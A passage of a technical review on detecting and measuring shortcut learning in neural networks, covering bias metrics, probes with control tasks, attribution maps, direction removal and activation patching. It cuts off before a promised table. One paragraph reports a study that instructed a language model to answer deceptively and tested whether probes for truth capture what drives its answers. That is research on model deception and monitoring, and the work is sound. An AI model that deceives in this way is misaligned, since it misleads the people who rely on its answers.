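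*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) reports on tests that covered parts of an image thought to matter for the task or, as a control, random parts. Covering the relevant parts usually lowered accuracy more. But on a 56-by-56 grid, random covering sometimes lowered it more, a sign that the networks were reacting to the holes themselves. The shape of a hole can also reveal what was removed. For example, cutting out a shirt along its outline leaves a shirt-shaped gap. Dembinsky and colleagues took steps to prevent such leaks.

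Removing the red square, however, doesn't produce a core-only image, because a missing square predicts "cow" in the training data. A neutral image would need something the model has never seen, such as a grey box over the corner.

Foreground preference also mixes reliance with competence. Models A and C never use the shortcut, so they guess on shortcut-only images and score 50%. On core-only images they score 90% and 57%. Their foreground preferences are therefore 40 and 7 points, though their reliance is the same. Reporting the two accuracies separately is more informative.

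### When the best possible classifier uses the shortcut too

So far, the standard of comparison has been a model that ignores the shortcut. This is reasonable if the core feature determines the label, as a clearly visible animal does, but the core feature may leave the label uncertain. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* includes this in its definition, under which the shortcut in the training data carries information about the target that the core feature lacks. The best possible classifier for that data then uses the shortcut, as in the earlier example of the cow-like animal with a red square.

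Hermann and colleagues measure reliance against that classifier. In their synthetic data, the class y is −1 or +1, and each example has two numerical features, a shortcut z_s and a core feature z_c. Within each class, the features follow bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred on yμ_s and yμ_c, and have correlation σ. The predictivity of a feature is the probability that its sign gives the right class,

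$$\rho_i = P\big(y=\operatorname{sign}(z_i)\big).$$

A larger μ means higher predictivity. For the red square, the corresponding figure is its alignment rate, 0.95.

Hermann and colleagues control a feature's availability, which is how easily a model can extract it. They can enlarge the feature by multiplying it by a constant before mixing it into the input, or pass it through layers of a random network, which the model must in effect undo. In images, they vary how much area the feature covers.

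For data like these, the best classifier adds up the two features with weights proportional to

$$\mu_s-\sigma\mu_c \quad\text{and}\quad \mu_c-\sigma\mu_s.$$

With σ = 0.6 and a core predictivity of 0.90, as in most of the experiments, the shortcut's weight is zero only if its predictivity is about 0.78. At 0.85, the shortcut should get about 40% of the core feature's weight.

To measure reliance, Hermann and colleagues record the model's answers ŷ at n = 900 probe points, spread evenly over a grid of shortcut and core values, and compute

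$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i \operatorname{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big| - \Big|\sum_i \hat y_i \operatorname{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big|\right).$$

The shortcut bias is the model's reliance minus the best classifier's:

$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}.$$

The factor 2/n works only if the answers are coded 0 and 1, although the class labels in the data are −1 and +1. A model that uses only the shortcut answers 1 on the half of the grid where z_s is positive, so the first sum is n/2, the second is zero, and reliance is +1. With answers coded −1 and +1, the first sum would be n and reliance would be +2, so the factor would have to be 1/n.

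The paper gives the range −1 to +1 for the bias as well, but the formula allows larger values. If the best classifier uses only the core feature (−1) and the model uses only the shortcut (+1), the bias is 2.

Reliance is effectively a test of which feature the model follows when the two conflict. On probes where the two features have the same sign, their contributions to the sums are equal and cancel. As long as the model's answers tend to agree with both features overall, the remainder is the share of conflicting probes on which the model follows the shortcut, minus the share on which it follows the core feature.

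In the paper's main example, a network trained on data with a less predictive but more available shortcut had a bias of 0.53, meaning that it followed the shortcut on 26.5 percentage points more of the conflicting probes than the best classifier did. With predictivities of 0.90 for the intended feature and 0.85 for the shortcut, the best classifier follows the shortcut on about 16% of conflicting probes, so a network with this bias would follow it on about 43%. A bias of 0.53 therefore doesn't mean that the shortcut decided 53% of the answers, or that the network usually followed it.

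The best classifier already accounts for predictivity, so Hermann and colleagues attribute any reliance on the shortcut beyond that classifier's to availability. When both features had a predictivity of 0.90, networks preferred the more available one. A sufficiently available shortcut could also override a more predictive core feature. Deeper networks showed more bias than linear models, which showed little.

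In these experiments the researchers set the availability themselves, whereas *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) estimates it for existing image datasets, including Waterbirds and coloured digits. The paper uses the neural tangent kernel, which describes mathematically how training on one example changes a network's output on others. It measures how closely a feature matches the patterns that the network should learn fastest according to the kernel. The shortcuts were less predictive than the core features but more available.

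Subtracting the best classifier's reliance on the shortcut from the network's shows whether the network uses the shortcut more than the training data justify. It doesn't show whether the network is safe to use elsewhere, because a network with zero bias may still rely on the shortcut and would then make extra mistakes once the shortcut is no longer informative.

The subtraction also doesn't distinguish model B from model C. If we treat the animal as the core feature, both have a reliance of −0.14, so they stay equal when we subtract the same number from each. Looking at the formula's two terms separately does distinguish them, because the shortcut term is 0.40 for B and zero for C.

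The game-theory paper by Li and colleagues defines shortcut bias without an optimal classifier, because it assumes a core feature that determines the label exactly. The definition compares pairs of inputs. In one kind of pair, the shortcut differs and the core feature is the same, as with a sheep with a square and another sheep without one. In the other kind, the shortcut is the same and the core feature differs. When the core feature fixes the label, the definition reduces to

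$$\text{bias} = \tfrac12\big[P(\text{answers differ} \mid \text{only shortcut differs}) + P(\text{answers match} \mid \text{only core differs})\big].$$

A perfect classifier scores zero and one that follows only the shortcut scores 1.

| Model | Conflict share | Reliance (Hermann and colleagues) | Pair-based bias (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | −0.80 | 0.18 |
| B | 43% | −0.14 | 0.43 |
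| C | 43% | −0.14 | 0.49 |
| D | 23% | −0.54 | 0.35 |

By this definition, model C is more biased than B, and a coin flip would score 0.50. The two sheep in a pair are different animals, so a model that often misclassifies animals will often give them different answers, regardless of how the square affects it. Li and colleagues prove that any model with an accuracy strictly between 0% and 100% has *some* shortcut in their sense, so their definition suits a theory of imperfect learning better than a test for one planted cue. An experimenter can remove much of the problem by using two versions of the same picture for the first kind of pair. The first probability then becomes the flip rate, which is 40% for B and zero for C.

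## What can be read from a model's internals

Flip tests and conflict tests need only a model's outputs. A researcher with access to the network can also examine the numbers it computes while producing an answer. These numbers may record the red square even if the answer doesn't depend on it.

### Training a probe

In an image classifier, the backbone turns a picture into a list of numbers, its features, and the head turns the features into an answer. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property, such as the presence of the square, from the features. The procedure has four steps:

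1. Freeze the trained network, so that nothing in it changes.
2. Run it on pictures with and without the square, and record the features z at one layer, perhaps 512 numbers per picture.
3. On some of these pictures, fit a classifier that predicts the square from z. The usual choice is linear, P(square | z) = σ(v·z + b), where v holds one weight per feature, b is a constant and σ converts any number into a probability.
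4. Measure the probe's accuracy on the remaining pictures.

High accuracy means that this kind of classifier can extract the information from the features. Some papers instead report the AUC, which is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random picture with the cue than to a random picture without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A probe's score depends on which pictures are used. If 95% of them are aligned, as in the training data, a probe that detects only the animal will be right about the square 95% of the time. On a balanced set, the same probe would score 50%.

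### Checking what the probe learned by itself

A probe can also score well because it is good at learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the features preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. They studied probes that predict parts of speech from a language model's features. Their control task gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These tags follow no linguistic rule, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

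| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units could memorise almost any tagging, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about the features.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. For pictures, each random label must belong to something that recurs, such as a background photograph in Hidayat's digit experiment. If every picture had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new pictures, so even a probe that memorises easily would look selective.

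A different control addresses the link between the square and the animal. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an internal state from a language model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes in the main analysis outperformed their controls, with AUC higher by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

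The equivalent control for the sheep and cows shuffles the "square" labels among the sheep and, separately, among the cows. At an alignment rate of 0.95, a control probe can still reach 95% by recognising the animal. If the real probe scores 100%, only the extra five points are evidence that it detects the square.

A probe's low selectivity may come partly from the features it reads. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but a different test in the same paper indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random tags. Features that identify each word also make random tags easier to learn, so part of the probe's accuracy on them may come from the features.

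Another approach measures how easily the probe learns. Voita and Titov, cited by Truong (2026) in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, counted the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the features. At one layer, accuracy was 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the control, but the real labels took 85 kilobits to transmit and the control labels took 470.

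### Readable but unused

Suppose a backbone produces just two features. One is u, the log-odds for "sheep" from the animal's looks. The other is s, which is 1 if the picture has a square and −1 if it doesn't. The head answers "sheep" when

$$u + ws > 0.$$

The value of w is log 19, or about 2.9, in a network that has learned the training data perfectly, and zero in model A. A probe can read s with 100% accuracy in both networks, because the probe uses only the features and w is part of the head.

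Larger networks have far more room to encode the square without it affecting the answer. A linear head that chooses between two classes uses only one weighted sum of the features. With 512 features, there are 511 independent directions in which they can vary without changing the answer, and any of these could encode the square.

A linear probe can also miss a shortcut that the model uses. Suppose model D's response to the square reverses with brightness, as in the earlier example. Its backbone could store the product of s and a brightness value that is 1 for bright pictures and −1 for dark ones. If half the pictures with a square and half the pictures without one are bright, a linear probe can't recover s from this product, even though the square affects the model's answer through it.

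Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, compared networks trained on skewed data with clean twins trained on roughly balanced data. In one task, the label was hair colour and the shortcut was gender. When only 50 of 10,000 training photographs conflicted with the shortcut, a probe read gender from the network with an AUC of 0.982. The AUC was still 0.972 for the balanced network, which had much higher worst-group accuracy. For sex in chest X-rays, the AUC was 0.924 for the skewed network and 0.909 for the balanced one. With a different network design, the X-ray figures were 0.877 and 0.758, so the shortcut is sometimes harder to read from the balanced network. But the AUC of 0.972 alone would not show that the hair-colour network was the clean twin.

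### Correlated cues and ICON

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, show how much a probe's score can depend on the audit data. They trained a network to classify skin lesions on images without any microscope artifact, so it couldn't have learned to use one. They then inserted the artifact into the audit images, mostly those of melanomas, and raised its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. The network stayed the same, but the importance that a linear probe gave the artifact rose to as much as 12% of the total for 18 artifacts and diagnoses, compared with 5.6% each under an even split.

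A second test used a network that did rely on the microscope artifact. Rane and colleagues added a timestamp that had never appeared in training and made it increasingly common in audit images with the microscope. The probe's score for the timestamp rose as the two became more correlated, because a probe can predict the timestamp by detecting the microscope artifact.

ICON, their alternative, measures how much of the variation in a layer's features each concept explains, given the other concepts and the label. It first finds uncorrelated combinations of the concepts and the label that the layer encodes. It then divides the variation in each combination among the concepts, assigning any shared part to the strongest contributor. In these tests, ICON scored the microscope and the timestamp at less than 1% each. When Rane and colleagues trained networks with more and more microscope artifacts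 in the melanoma images, the ICON score for the artifact at the output rose from about zero to 43%.

ICON was also tested on simulated images, for which the correct scores could be calculated. As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that probes gave the irrelevant ones grew by a factor of 8 to 12, compared with at most 1.2 for ICON. Inside the network, ICON was more accurate than seven other methods, but at the output a standard regression measure did slightly better.

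If the square and the label nearly always agree in the audit images, the rule for shared variation may make ICON attribute the square's effect to the label. The skin experiment doesn't test this case, because only 10% of the melanomas in the audit images for the learned microscope shortcut had the artifact.

ICON's score for a hidden layer still measures the shortcut's presence. In the two-feature example, s adds to the variation in model A's features even though the model's head ignores s. Rane and colleagues saw something similar in the clean skin network, which encoded the microscope in its early layers and filtered it out later. Scores at the output are more relevant to reliance because no later layer can discard the information.

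### A new head on balanced data

A researcher can also freeze the backbone and train a new head for the original task. In the two-feature example, a head that learns its training data perfectly gives the square the weight

$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where p is the alignment rate of the data used to train the *head*. At 0.95 this is 2.9, and at 0.5 it is zero. A head trained on balanced data therefore ignores the square, even though the backbone still encodes it.

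Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2023) retrained the last layer as a remedy in *Last Layer Re-training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, using deep feature reweighting, the method mentioned earlier in connection with NICO++. In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) trained balanced heads on several backbones for the same hair-colour task on celebrity photographs. Worst-group accuracy was about 79% to 84%, compared with 43.9% for ordinary training with the original head. A linear head can only weight the features and add them up, so the backbone must already have contained the information about hair colour, and the low score came largely from how the original head weighted it.

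Mohammad and Younis measured how retraining only a model's last layer affects its reliance on a shortcut. They planted the shortcut by tinting ships' hulls red or blue, with the superstructure as the core feature. Retraining on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy from 37% to 73% and cut the flip rate from 39% to 12%. The features were the same before and after, so a probe on them would have given the same reading both times.

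Balanced retraining doesn't always work this well. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, studied skin images in which a coloured patch appeared only beside benign lesions. They pasted patches beside malignant lesions to create the worst group. Retraining the head on balanced data raised accuracy in this group from 37% to only 51%. Some features responded mainly to the patch and others mainly to the lesion, but many switched between the two from image to image, and a new head can't separate information that the backbone has mixed within one feature. When they removed the features most focused on the patch and then retrained the head, accuracy reached 56%. A low score after retraining could also mean that the features contain the information but a linear head can't extract it.

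### A new head on biased data

Deng and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, training new heads on the original skewed data. They used backbones from several training methods, including group DRO, which had achieved high worst-group accuracy. In a separate test, they resumed ordinary training of the whole network for 30 passes through the skewed data. The table gives worst-group accuracy for each test and the accuracy of a linear probe for gender, averaged over three runs. The "centroid penalty", their own addition to training, pulls together the average features of men and women with the same hair colour.

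| Training | Original head | New head, skewed data | Whole network, 30 more passes | Gender probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.9% | 40.0% | 40.9% | 93.2% |
| Balanced head | 80.6% | 42.2% | 43.7% | 91.9% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 40.7% | 42.6% | 92.5% |
| Balanced head + centroid penalty | 81.9% | 44.4% | 63.5% | 67.5% |
| Group DRO + centroid penalty | 88.0% | 64.1% | 44.4% | 72.2% |

The group DRO backbone did barely better than the ordinary one with a new head trained on skewed data. Group DRO's protection was lost after either kind of retraining on skewed data, which matters to anyone who plans to reuse the backbone.

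This test does not show that the original group DRO network relied on gender. Even a perfect model A would fail it if its backbone encoded the square and the animal's looks were often ambiguous, because the new head would learn w = 2.9 whatever the old head did. The original head's accuracy is better evidence. It was at least 86.3% in every group, so accuracy on aligned and conflicting examples can differ by at most 13.7 points.

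We also can't attribute the whole drop from 86.3% to 40.7% to gender. Deng and colleagues note that a new head also differs in how it is optimised and in how much useful signal it gets from the features. As usual, worst-group accuracy doesn't distinguish between models B and C, since a new head might miss blond hair on women as well as on men. We should interpret the probe's 92.5% with similar care, because gender and hair colour are correlated and the sexes aren't equally common in the photographs.

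Even the two retraining tests gave different results for the centroid penalty, so resistance to one kind of retraining is poor evidence of resistance to another. Combined with group DRO, the penalty helped considerably when only a new head was trained, but barely when training resumed on the whole network. With a balanced head, the pattern was reversed, although the 63.5% result had a standard deviation of 12.7 points across runs.

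Deng and colleagues also measured the squared distance between the average features of men and women with the same hair colour. Across their six training methods without the penalty, backbones with larger distances tended to do better with a new skewed head, contrary to what one might expect. The backbone with the smallest distance, 0.037, had the lowest worst-group accuracy, 36.5%, while the two with the largest distances, 0.154 and 0.298, had the highest, about 45%. Part of the problem is that the distance depends on the scale of the features. Doubling every feature and halving the head's weights quadruples the distance but leaves every answer unchanged.

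### Attribution maps

An attribution map gives each part of an input a number for its contribution to the model's answer, usually shown as a heatmap. One common method, Grad-CAM, uses a late layer of the network, where each channel k is a coarse map A^k of where some pattern occurs in the picture. It computes

$$\text{map} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big),$$

where α_k is the average gradient of the class score with respect to channel k, or roughly how much the score rises when that channel's values do.

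A saliency map can miss the shortcut entirely, even though a bright patch over the red square looks like direct evidence of reliance. Bacha and George applied Grad-CAM to a picture of a sheep that their network had misclassified as a cow because the picture lacked the square. The map couldn't highlight a missing square, and they found the shortcut only by tracing the prediction back to pixels in the *training* images. Even when the cue is present, a map of a single picture may not reveal it. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) therefore combines maps from many pictures by the objects they highlight, and detects shortcuts that appear in only a small fraction of the pictures.

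Achara and colleagues' method, OSCAR, turns maps into a score by comparing three networks: the one under test, a balanced baseline, and one trained to predict the shortcut attribute, such as gender. For each network, they divide the pictures into regions, rank the regions by their Grad-CAM values and take the median rank of each region over all test pictures. They then use the baseline's ranks to predict those of the other two networks, and correlate what is left over:

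$$\rho = \operatorname{corr}\big(r_{\text{test}}-\hat r_{\text{test}},\; r_{\text{gender}}-\hat r_{\text{gender}}\big).$$

Here r is a network's list of ranks and r̂ is the list predicted from the baseline. A high ρ means the tested network departs from the baseline towards regions that matter for gender. For the most skewed celebrity data, ρ was about 0.96 with one network design and 0.85 with another. As the researchers added conflicting examples to the training data, ρ fell and eventually became negative. On X-rays, it fell towards zero.

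Mohammad and Younis judged maps less favourably. In the experiment with tinted hulls, they measured the share of each map's total that fell on the hull, which covered about 12% of the image. Besides Grad-CAM, they tested Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the effect.

| Training | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | RISE | Flip rate |
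|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34% | 21% | 12% | 39% |
| Equal group sizes | 32% | 18% | 12% | 34% |
| Extra weight on early mistakes | 36% | 23% | 12% | 34% |
| Group DRO | 33% | 18% | 12% | 20% |
| Balanced head | 31% | 20% | 12% | 12% |

The flip rate varied by 27 points across training methods, but no kind of map varied by more than five points. Mohammad and Younis conclude that maps show where the shortcut is but not how much the model depends on it. RISE doesn't seem to show even the location, since its 12% is what an evenly spread map would give. The Grad-CAM maps probably varied so little because retraining the head changes the weights α_k but not the channels A^k. If many channels respond to the hull for different reasons, much of the heat will stay there however the weights change.

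OSCAR's success contradicts this result less than it may seem to. A correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the departures from the baseline, so dividing all of them by ten leaves ρ unchanged. Small but consistent shifts in the maps could therefore produce a high ρ, and Mohammad and Younis noticed that small changes in Grad-CAM can track worst-group accuracy. Achara and colleagues also varied the training data, which changes the backbone, whereas the largest drop in the ships' flip rate came from changing only the head. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* points out another limit of OSCAR's averaging, which assumes that the shortcut contributes in the same place in every picture. If the square's position varied between pictures, its contribution could average out.

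Other methods score named concepts instead of regions. TCAV finds a direction in the features that separates pictures with a concept from pictures without it, much as a linear probe does, and measures how the class score changes along that direction. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) compares TCAV with a new method, also called Hide and Seek, which hides the concept in the picture and records the change in the predicted probability. On celebrity photographs, with one network design, the rank correlation with a reference score was 0.62 for Hide and Seek and 0.32 for TCAV. On photographs of everyday scenes, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.03.

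Tokas and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may favour their method, because both the method and the reference scores involve hiding concepts. This less easily explains TCAV's low figures, since a score that measured reliance should at least roughly predict what happens when the concept is hidden. The reference scores are also an imperfect measure of reliance, because a network can react to the hiding itself.

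## Changing the internals and watching the answer

A probe can detect the red square in a network's features even if the head doesn't use it. To learn whether the network relies on the square, a researcher can alter the internals and see whether the answers change.

### Removing a direction

The simplest alteration deletes the direction in the features that goes with the shortcut. Deng and colleagues find it by comparing averages. If μ₁ is the average list of features for pictures with the cue and μ₀ the average for pictures without it, then

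$$v = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\lVert \mu_1-\mu_0\rVert}, \qquad \tilde z = z - (z\cdot v)\,v.$$

The first formula gives a direction of length 1, and the second subtracts the part of the features z that lies along that direction, giving z̃. The researcher then runs the unchanged head on z̃ and counts how many answers change.

The earlier network with two features answers "sheep" when u + ws > 0. On balanced data, pictures with and without the square have the same average u, so v points along s alone and removing v sets s to zero. This changes none of Model A's answers, because its w is 0, but a network with w = 2.9 changes its answer wherever the square had outweighed the animal.

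On skewed data the same recipe goes wrong. Suppose u averages 3 for sheep and −3 for cows. At an alignment rate of 0.95, pictures with the square have an average u of 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 3 = 2.7, and pictures without it have −2.7. The two averages differ by 5.4 in u and by only 2 in s, so the supposed "square" direction consists mostly of the animal. After the removal, a head that reads only u answers "sheep" when

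$$u > 2.7\,s.$$

After the edit, model A classifies a sheep with a square and u = 2 as a cow, although it previously classified this example correctly at odds of about 7 to 1. The edit has made model A's answers depend on the square, which it never used before.

Deng and colleagues warn about this problem and treat the drop in accuracy after the removal as a measure of sensitivity, not as proof that the network uses the attribute. One remedy is to fit the direction on data balanced over both the class and the cue, as Wang and Lu (2026) do in *Inference Dynamics* when they erase background cues. Balancing can't help if the network stores the cue and the core feature together. Many features in the skin-image networks of Le and colleagues combined the two in this way.

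### Amnesic probing and its controls

The test goes back to Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), who studied in *Amnesic Probing* which grammatical properties the language model BERT uses to predict words. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, then removed the directions it used. Because a property with many values occupies many directions, they repeated this until a new classifier did hardly better than always guessing the most common value.

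Deleting anything from the features may do damage, so a control run removed an equal number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
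| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing the detailed part of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 44 points more than removing random directions did, which is good evidence that BERT uses it. Phrase boundaries were also easy for a probe to read, but removing them did not lower accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal, though six is a small sample.

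The result for grammatical relations is weaker evidence than the 7.1% suggests. BERT has only 768 features at this layer, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing random directions was nearly as destructive. As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the network the true property back as an extra input, retrained the layer that predicts the words, and checked whether accuracy recovered. It recovered fully for the broad part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the removal had also removed other information.

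For a planted shortcut with two values, the random control is too weak a comparison. A random direction in a space of 512 features contains on average 1/512 of the features' squared length, so removing it changes almost nothing, and almost any meaningful direction will look important beside it. Removing the direction of another property that is equally easy to read from the features would be a tougher comparison.

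### When removal changes nothing

A null result may hold only for the inputs tested. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word BERT had to predict, as in BERT's own training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. They also suggest that an earlier part of the network may already have used the phrase boundary information before they removed it.

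The model may also have a backup copy of the information about the square. In the earlier example, a linear probe missed model D's product of square and brightness. This product has the same average with and without the square, so v doesn't capture it either, and the head can still use it after the removal.

Wang and Lu report a result that suggests a network can keep a backup copy of a cue. They studied image classifiers with background and object shortcuts, and applied an erasure method that prevents linear probes from recovering the cue. A probe's accuracy on the last features before the head fell from 92.4% to 50.4%, which is chance. They then measured how far the network's predicted probabilities were from those for a matched picture without the original cue. The distance was still 27% of what it had been before the erasure.

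Even a perfect erasure could have left nearly that much, so the figure doesn't establish that a copy survived. In the background tasks, the matched picture had the opposite kind of background, such as water instead of land. Erasing the difference between land and water should leave a prediction about halfway between the two. The distance measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, grows roughly with the square of a small shift, so a halfway shift counts as about 25% of a full one. A better test would be to swap the background after the erasure and see whether the answer still changes.

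### What a probe reads and what drives the answer

A direction may affect a model's answers even if some of its parts have no effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* splits such a direction into parts. The researchers instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model, to answer deceptively when judging factual statements true or false. They took the direction from a probe that detects whether a statement is true. Removing the whole direction at one layer flipped 18.1% of the answers.

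They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's numbers as a combination of features. This one had 16,384 features, with only a few active at a time. They ranked the features twice, first by how closely each lined up with the probe's direction, then by how much a small change in each would move the model's preference between "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though fewer than one would be expected by chance. The next table compares sets of 16 features.

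| Features removed | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment with the probe and by activity | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Largest effect of a small change | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Removing the features most closely aligned with the probe changed its reading three times as much as removing the features high in both rankings, but flipped only half as many answers. The smaller number of flips can't be explained by removing less activity, because the aligned features made up 13.9% of the layer's total and the others 5.7%. This comparison is a better control than removing 16 random features, which usually contribute almost nothing because so few features are active at a time.

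In the first row, the set that flipped the most answers also moved the probe the most, which complicates the contrast between reading and driving. The researchers chose this set by how much each feature contributed to the probe's reading, which depends on the feature's activity as well as its alignment with the probe. So a probe can help find the features that affect the answer, but its weights alone are a poor guide.

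The direction of the flips also matters. In a run on 800 statements, removing the features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the removal pushed the model towards "False" without making it more honest. In an experiment with a planted shortcut, the corresponding check is whether answers flip away from the one the shortcut indicates. The study covers one model, one layer and a probe for truth, so the percentages may not apply to planted cues.

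### Replacing states with those from a picture without the cue

Deleting a direction can produce features that the network would never produce by itself. Wang and Lu avoid part of this problem by taking replacements from the network's own computation:

1. Run the network on the original picture and on a matched picture without the cue, and save the internal states at every layer.
2. Run the original picture again, but at one layer replace the states at the cue's location with those from the other picture.
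3. Let the remaining layers compute an answer from this mixture.

Let S be the score, before conversion to a probability, of the class that the network predicts for the original picture. The withdrawability at layer ℓ is

$$W_\ell = \frac{S_{\text{cue}} - S_\ell}{S_{\text{cue}} - S_{\text{no cue}}},$$

where S_ℓ is the score after the replacement. A value of 1 means that the replacement undoes the cue's whole effect, and a value of 0 means that it changes nothing. Wang and Lu also measure locality, the share of the total difference between the two runs that lies at the cue's location.

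Suppose the score for "sheep" is 5.0 with the red square and 2.0 without it, so the square's effect is 3.0.

| Layer | Locality | Score after replacement | Withdrawability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90% | 2.3 | 2.7/3.0 = 0.9 |
| Middle | 40% | 2.6 | 2.4/3.0 = 0.8 |
| Late | 15% | 4.7 | 0.3/3.0 = 0.1 |

By the middle layer, most of the difference has spread beyond the corner with the square, but replacing the states in that corner still undoes most of the effect. By the late layer, replacing them no longer does this, because other parts of the picture now carry the square's influence.

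Wang and Lu found this order in most cases on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, with both a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a set of patches. In 86% to 93% of cases, withdrawability fell to 0.2 or less and stayed there for at least three layers. This low stretch began at a median depth of 57% to 66% of the way through the network. Where locality also fell permanently to half its starting value or less, it did so before withdrawability did in 80% to 89% of cases.

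The choice of thresholds partly explains this order. If both scores fell from 1 to 0 at the same pace, locality would reach 0.5 before withdrawability reached 0.2. Wang and Lu tried withdrawability thresholds from 0.1 to 0.3, and locality still came first in about 84% of cases, but even 0.3 is well below 0.5. In the transformer, withdrawability also has to disappear by the end of the last layer, because the head normally reads a single summary position, which the replacement never touches. The result for the convolutional network is therefore more informative.

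Several checks support the finding that local control is lost. When Wang and Lu enlarged the replaced region, control was lost later, but the loss was still common. Replacing a background with another of the same kind didn't reproduce the pattern. They also trained a separate module to reconstruct the missing states. Its best worst-group accuracy was 6.1 to 8.6 points higher when it acted before control was lost than when it acted after.

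The loss applies to one location only. Replacing *all* the states at any layer, however late, would give exactly the same answer as the picture without the cue. The score is also unstable when the cue has little effect, because the denominator is then close to zero. Wang and Lu therefore kept only cases in which removing the cue lowered the score by at least 0.5, about half of the usable pairs, so their percentages describe only pictures on which the network clearly responded to the cue.

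### Training some blocks on clean data

Direction removal and state replacement both work on a network that is already trained. Tsoy and Konstantinov instead investigate how skewed data affect each part of a network during training. They start with the difference in error between a model trained on skewed data and an otherwise identical model trained on clean data, then train hybrids in which some blocks of layers learn from clean data and the others from skewed data.

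Let E be the error on clean test data. Its first subscript gives the training data of the lower blocks and its second that of the upper blocks, with S for skewed and C for clean. Two comparisons describe the lower blocks:

$$\text{encoding} = E_{SS}-E_{CS}, \qquad \text{forgetting} = E_{SC}-E_{CC}.$$

In the first comparison, the upper blocks always train on skewed data, where the shortcut helps predict the label. Any extra error comes from lower blocks that make the shortcut easier to use. In the second, the upper blocks train on clean data, where the shortcut is useless, so extra error suggests that the lower blocks have lost information about the core feature.

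Suppose the errors are 25% for the skewed model, 5% for the clean twin, 11% with only the lower blocks clean and 8% with only the upper blocks clean. Encoding is then 25 − 11 = 14 points and forgetting is 8 − 5 = 3 points. They don't add up to the total gap of 20 points because each belongs to a different way of dividing it. Encoding leaves 11 − 5 = 6 points, which come from training the upper blocks on skewed data above clean lower blocks. Forgetting leaves 25 − 8 = 17 points, which come from training the upper blocks on skewed data above skewed lower blocks.

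A hybrid built from two already trained networks would fail simply because its parts had not been trained together. Tsoy and Konstantinov therefore train the hybrid alongside an ordinary network. At each step, they train the ordinary network on a clean batch, copy its updated blocks into the hybrid, and train the hybrid's other blocks on a skewed version of the same batch. This lets all the blocks adapt to one another during training.

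They applied this to the photographs with a digit in the corner, the composite birds and the celebrity photographs, using four network designs, each divided into six blocks. The table gives results for single blocks of ResNet-18 when the digits were strongly visible and 127 of every 128 images were skewed. Each figure is a share of the 21-point difference between the skewed model and its twin.

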